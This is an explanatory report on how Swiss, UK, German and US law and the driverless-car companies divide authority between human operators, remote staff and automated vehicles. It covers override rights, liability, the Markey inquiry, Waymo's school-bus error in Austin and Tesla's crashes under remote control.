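The Swiss Federal Council's ordinance on automated driving, *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), has applied since March 2025. It requires that a person be able to deactivate an automated driving system intuitively and at any time. The system must also have functions for avoiding accidents, be protected against unlawful interference by third parties, and give the highest priority to protecting human life.

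A human operator must supervise each driverless car while it is in service. She checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and confirms them, proposes others or orders a manoeuvre to minimise risk. The ordinance's use of "proposes" suggests that the car may refuse her manoeuvre. But the article on her duties doesn't specify when it must refuse, so that duty must come from the general requirements about accidents and human life. This seems the most natural reading, though it is less certain than Germany's express rule.

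Under the ordinance, a person who drives a driverless car manually, from inside or by remote control, is its driver, but the operator is not. The car may switch between automated and manual control only at a standstill, so nobody can lawfully take over the steering of a moving driverless car, whether to save a pedestrian or to hit one. The operator can still order a moving car to minimise risk.

Swiss law also makes it much easier to identify who gave a harmful command. A driverless car must record each command the operator sends and each interruption of the link to her. She must work in Switzerland, which makes it easier for Swiss police to question or arrest her. For Level 3 cars, the Swiss Federal Council's ordinance requires a record whenever the system suppresses or weakens the driver's input. This implies that some systems will do so, but the ordinance doesn't specify when they should.

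The recorder runs only while the automated driving system is on. If a driver turns the system off and then steers into a crowd, the recorder logs the deactivation but not what the driver does next. Investigators would have to rely on other data, such as video or the separate crash recorders that many cars have.

### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needed constant human supervision, for example to approve every crash decision, would not qualify as self-driving.

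The Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. A car that obeyed an order to run somebody down would clearly fall short of a careful driver. But the standard is too general to give an engineer much help in deciding whether the car should resist an occupant's sudden swerve. The government can set more precise requirements for authorising each type of vehicle, and could use them to settle the question.

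Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some journeys have a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to take control. She is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but is responsible for her own driving once she takes over. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for oversight. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so British courts have had little opportunity to interpret it.

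### California and the United States

California's Vehicle Code comes close to requiring an unconditional override for cars with someone in the driver's seat. The manufacturer must certify that this person can take control in several ways, including by using the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. The provision contains no exception for an input that would cause a collision.

Since 2018, the state's deployment rules have required driverless cars to have a communication link with a remote operator. Manufacturers must also certify that their cars can detect and respond to intrusions and false commands. These requirements protect against impostors, but they don't cover a harmful command from an authorised employee, because it is neither an intrusion nor a false command.

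Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to order companies to keep driverless cars out of an area. A company that receives an order has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The order goes to the company, so the police need no direct channel into the cars, and an impostor would have to deceive the company's staff or break into its systems. The power can help during a fire or a shooting, but two minutes is too slow for a crash that is about to happen.

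At the federal level, NHTSA can act against unsafe vehicles through recalls, but its guidance on automated driving systems is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency began updating this guidance in July 2026. The proposed chapters include ones on remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until July 2027, so the final guidance is unlikely before then, and it would still be voluntary.

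### What a right to deactivate leaves open

German law for cars with a driver and the Swiss ordinance both require that a human be able to deactivate the system at any time. The effect of deactivation depends on what the car does next. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, and the occupant presses the deactivation button just as the software is about to brake. If the car hands over control immediately and the occupant does nothing, it hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. If deactivation instead makes the car brake hard, it stops about 8 metres short of her. Both designs let a human deactivate the system, but only the first lets a malicious occupant use deactivation to hurt someone.

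A right to deactivate the system does not determine whether a car may refuse an order to carry out a manoeuvre, such as a remote worker's instruction to drive over an object, because the system stays on. A separate duty to avoid accidents helps, but the law still needs a rule for which prevails when that duty conflicts with a human's power over the car. Section 1e provides one for manoeuvres that a technical supervisor specifies. Regulation 157 permits a car to put safety first but does not require it.

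Legislators have reasons to leave the matter open. They may not yet know how often a car will wrongly refuse a good instruction, and a detailed rule could lock in a poor design. A driver also needs some way to correct a car that mistakes a shadow for a person. But engineers have to program some response, so if the law does not specify one, each manufacturer will decide for itself, and it may give more thought to customers who dislike being overruled than to pedestrians.

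Germany's duty to refuse could be a model for other countries, but its wording is strict. Almost any manoeuvre in traffic endangers somebody slightly, so a car programmed to apply the word "endanger" literally might never move. The authorities that approve cars will have to decide how much risk counts as endangerment.

### Who answers for a harmful command?

A person who deliberately orders a car to run somebody over commits much the same crime as one who drives into the victim. Prosecutors do not need a special offence for this, but it is hard to prove who gave the order and what that person knew. If a remote worker says he mistook a man on the road for an empty bag, the camera images he saw matter as much as the command he sent.

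Compensation is more complicated, because the attacker may have no money or never be found. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if not at fault. If somebody uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is generally liable instead, unless the keeper negligently made the misuse possible. An intruder who takes over a car remotely would probably count as such a user, so the owner might escape liability unless he had been careless with his account, for example by leaving the password on the dashboard.

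A German insurer need not pay for harm that its policyholder causes deliberately, although there is a compensation fund for victims in such cases. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. If a murderer instructed a car to kill someone, a court might have to decide whether the car was driving itself and whether the death was an accident.

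The manufacturer may have to pay even if someone else gave the order. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Courts must consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm. If an intruder exploits a weakness that the manufacturer should have fixed, the victim can claim full compensation from the manufacturer. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to secure their command channels.

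It is less clear whether a car is defective when it obeys an authorised person who means harm. The victim's lawyer could argue that the public is entitled to expect a car to brake for a pedestrian whatever its owner says. The manufacturer could reply that drivers have always been able to misuse cars, and that the law required it to let the driver override the software. That defence would be strong if the law gave the driver an unconditional override, but weak if the law allowed or required the car to refuse.

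## How do driverless services divide authority between remote staff and the car?

No federal standard in the United States governs the remote staff who assist driverless cars, so each company decides what they may do. Much of what is publicly known about those decisions comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and Waymo replied two weeks later. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox replied in March. The inquiry covered only companies operating in the United States, so it left out Baidu in China and all European operators.

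The companies were answering a critic, and most withheld details as trade secrets. Their letters are good evidence of how they intend their cars to behave, but weaker evidence of what happens when a remote worker makes a mistake.

### One request to Waymo's staff

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from cars rather than watching them drive. Suppose a delivery van blocks half the lane. According to Waymo's letter, the car sends a request to a free agent who has passed a test for that kind of task. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers a question or suggests a path around the van. Meanwhile, the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo said the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers.

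If the answer arrives in time, the car checks it against the current scene and can accept, delay or reject it. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the traffic, and the car did so. After helping a car, the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another. Waymo said cars get an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, but did not give a more exact figure.

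Waymo's remote agents can verify or replace the car's plan, but they can't steer, and the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that an agent's guidance was "just one additional input", The Blaze reported.

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the United States can make it move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* repeats Waymo's statement that nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo did not say whether the car would still brake for a person in front of it.

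Remote staff have less control after a crash. A Waymo car alerts an operator within about a tenth of a second to confirm the collision, but Waymo designed it to pull over with or without that confirmation. The Cruise taxi dragged a woman while pulling over in 2023, and a Waymo car that failed to detect somebody underneath might do the same without waiting for a human check. The car in Santa Monica stayed in its lane after hitting the child, but Waymo didn't explain what makes a car stay there instead of pulling over.

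Waymo reported that TÜV SÜD, an outside certification company, spent several days auditing one of Waymo's remote assistance centres in 2025 and confirmed that the staff were following an industry guide and were not driving the cars. Such an audit can establish that staff are trained and have no steering controls, but it is much less useful for finding out how often they give a wrong answer.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

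Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) puts the fleet at about 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 per agent on duty. The ratio may have changed since then. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June.

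All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on the rate. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles, but they could also be idle for most of a shift. The rate matters because a car that needs advice every three miles gives a careless or malicious worker a thousand times as many chances to do harm as one that needs it every 3,000 miles.

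About half of Waymo's remote agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The agents abroad need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objected that no other company in the inquiry has a substantial share of remote staff without an American licence, and that traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules and leaves collisions and dealings with the police to a team based entirely in the United States. Only Florida requires remote operators to be in the country, according to a letter from Markey's office.

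Most of the companies check driving records and test for drugs, but training and working hours vary. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request and recertifies them every six months. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

### What the other companies allow

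The table draws on the seven letters and on figures for link delay that some companies later gave Markey's staff. Apart from the locations, nearly everything in it is a company's description of its own system.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Can the car refuse an unsafe instruction? | One-way delay | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Yes | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
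| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | It can refuse a takeover; not stated for commands after that | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Zoox | No | Yes | 333 ms at worst | United States |
| May Mobility | No | Yes | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | Yes | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | Yes | 200 ms | United States |
| Aurora (lorries) | No | Yes | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |

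Zoox, which runs robotaxis, calls its remote workers tacticians. A tactician sees and hears what the car's sensors pick up, sees what the car plans to do next, and can suggest a path. The car keeps final control of its trajectory. In its letter, Zoox promises that the car will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the tactician was looking at an outdated picture. If its tacticians get too busy, Zoox can take robotaxis out of service. It operates under a federal exemption that allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

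At Motional, remote agents mainly check plans that the car proposes. When the car encounters an unusual traffic arrangement, it stops, sends an agent a description and a proposed plan, and waits. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a crowded pick-up area. The car checks the approved plan again as it sets off and stays put if something is in the way. In limited cases, such as at an emergency scene, the agent can also direct the car to move or stop. Motional uses human-reviewed plans to train its software, so a mistaken approval could later affect other cars if nobody catches it.

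May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired or come from an unauthorised source. A command that was correct when it was given can become dangerous later. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

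Markey and Waymo disagree about whether distance increases the delay. Waymo said its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer. Both statements are correct, but the extra tenth of a second matters mainly when a worker is driving the car remotely.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its remote staff drive cars in service. They usually start with milder measures. Tesla's letter lists suggesting a path, changing the destination, restarting the car's systems and nudging the car forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, a worker can take direct control, but only if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and grants access. The car then limits the worker to 10 mph. But elsewhere in the letter, Tesla said direct control can begin only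 from a standstill.

Tesla did not say how long the delay is on its remote link, although it has the most reason to measure it. Research cited by Markey's office found that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 0.3 seconds, during which a car going 10 mph travels 1.3 metres.

The company also did not say whether automatic braking stays on while a worker drives. Markey's office reported that every company had promised its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Tesla's published letter contains no such promise for when a worker drives the car directly. It describes limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's systems.

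The crash reports suggest that these limits do not stop a remote worker from crashing the car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an analysis by Electrek, an electric-car news site, of Tesla's reports to NHTSA.

| Date and place | What the car hit under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
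| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The two August collisions damaged only property, and neither car had passengers. A metal fence is not hard to detect, so in July 2025 the software either lacked the authority to stop the worker or didn't use it. It might not have protected a person standing in front of the fence either, which makes this channel more dangerous than Waymo's if someone malicious uses it.

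These five cases make up about one in seven of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports, but they can't show how well its remote staff drive. Tesla does not disclose how often the staff take control. They also take over when the software is already stuck, often in a tight space, so they would probably have more collisions per mile than the software even if they drove well.

Tesla's remote staff can also lock and unlock the doors. If attackers surround a car, unlocking it could do more harm than any command to move, and a check for obstacles in the car's path would not prevent that harm.

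### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote worker involved a Waymo car and a school bus. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a self-driving car stopped at a school bus that was loading students and asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its arms were still out. The car didn't hit anyone. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

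In its account, the NTSB does not describe what the agent saw on the screen. A blurred image, a hasty click and a badly framed camera view would each need a different remedy. Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether the link was slow, but neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and was asked what was visible, not what Texas law required. The bus was stopped with its signals on as several other cars passed, so a picture half a second old would almost certainly have shown the same thing. Five human drivers who were looking directly at the bus also passed it illegally.

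Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt that driverless cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject any guidance they deem unsafe, but the car in Austin acted on the agent's answer. The agent was answering a factual question from the car, not suggesting a path. A car can reject a path that runs into an object it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its own software could not resolve.

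The car could still have weighed the agent's answer against what it had detected. Suppose an agent answers "No" 2% of the time when the signals are active and 98% of the time when they are not. If the car had estimated a 10% chance of active signals before asking, a "No" would reduce it to about 0.2%, and driving on might be reasonable. If it had estimated 90%, the chance after a "No" would still be about 16%, which is far too high when children may be crossing. The NTSB has not said how high the car's estimate was. Because the car was empty, waiting would have done very little harm in either case.

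Most of the scrutiny of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses has concerned their software. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still on or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said it had finished updating the cars in November, two months before the agent's wrong answer. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

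In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it. The review covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March. It is not clear how many of these cars had consulted a remote agent first, so the "No" on 12 January could be a rare lapse or one of many.

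### Telling a mistake from sabotage

The accounts of the Austin school bus and of Tesla's collisions are evidence that vetted, trained workers get simple things wrong and that the car does not always catch the error. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a worker wanted to hurt anybody.

Error rates are poor evidence about deliberate misuse, because a remote agent's malicious "No" leaves the same log entry as a careless one. Suppose an agent answers 4,000 requests a month and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 40 errors. One deliberate wrong answer would raise the total to 41, and investigators could not detect it by auditing average performance. They would need the images the agent saw, how long the agent took to answer and some reason to suspect a motive. The companies say they log every session, but they keep the logs themselves.

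No sabotage by remote staff is known, but the evidence is too limited to show that it is very unlikely. Waymo would need about 300 people working 40 hours a week to keep 70 remote staff on duty around the clock. If one worker in 100 committed a deliberate act each year, the chance of a year with no cases would still be about 5%. One year without a known case among 300 workers is therefore only weak evidence against annual rates below 1%, even if somebody would recognise every case.

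Some of the companies' arrangements make it harder to target a particular person. Waymo's agents take requests from a shared pool, and Tesla's can connect only to a car that the company's software assigns to them. An agent who wanted to hurt a former partner would have to wait for her car to need help and then happen to get the request. At Waymo, the chance of getting it would be about 1 in 70 if all the agents took the same kinds of request. These arrangements don't protect against an agent who doesn't care who gets hurt.

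In his February letter, Markey warned of a larger threat, that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). If Waymo's description is accurate, this overstates what its agents can do. Intruders at a centre in the Philippines could not steer a car or reach one that had not asked for help. But they could answer "No" to every question about a school bus until Waymo noticed and sent the requests elsewhere.

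When the report came out on 31 March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and said he would introduce a bill. The bill would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for link delay, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If those reports included the number of requests and the share that staff answered wrongly, regulators could measure honest mistakes for the first time. To look for sabotage, they would also need access to the individual sessions in which a wrong answer put someone in danger.
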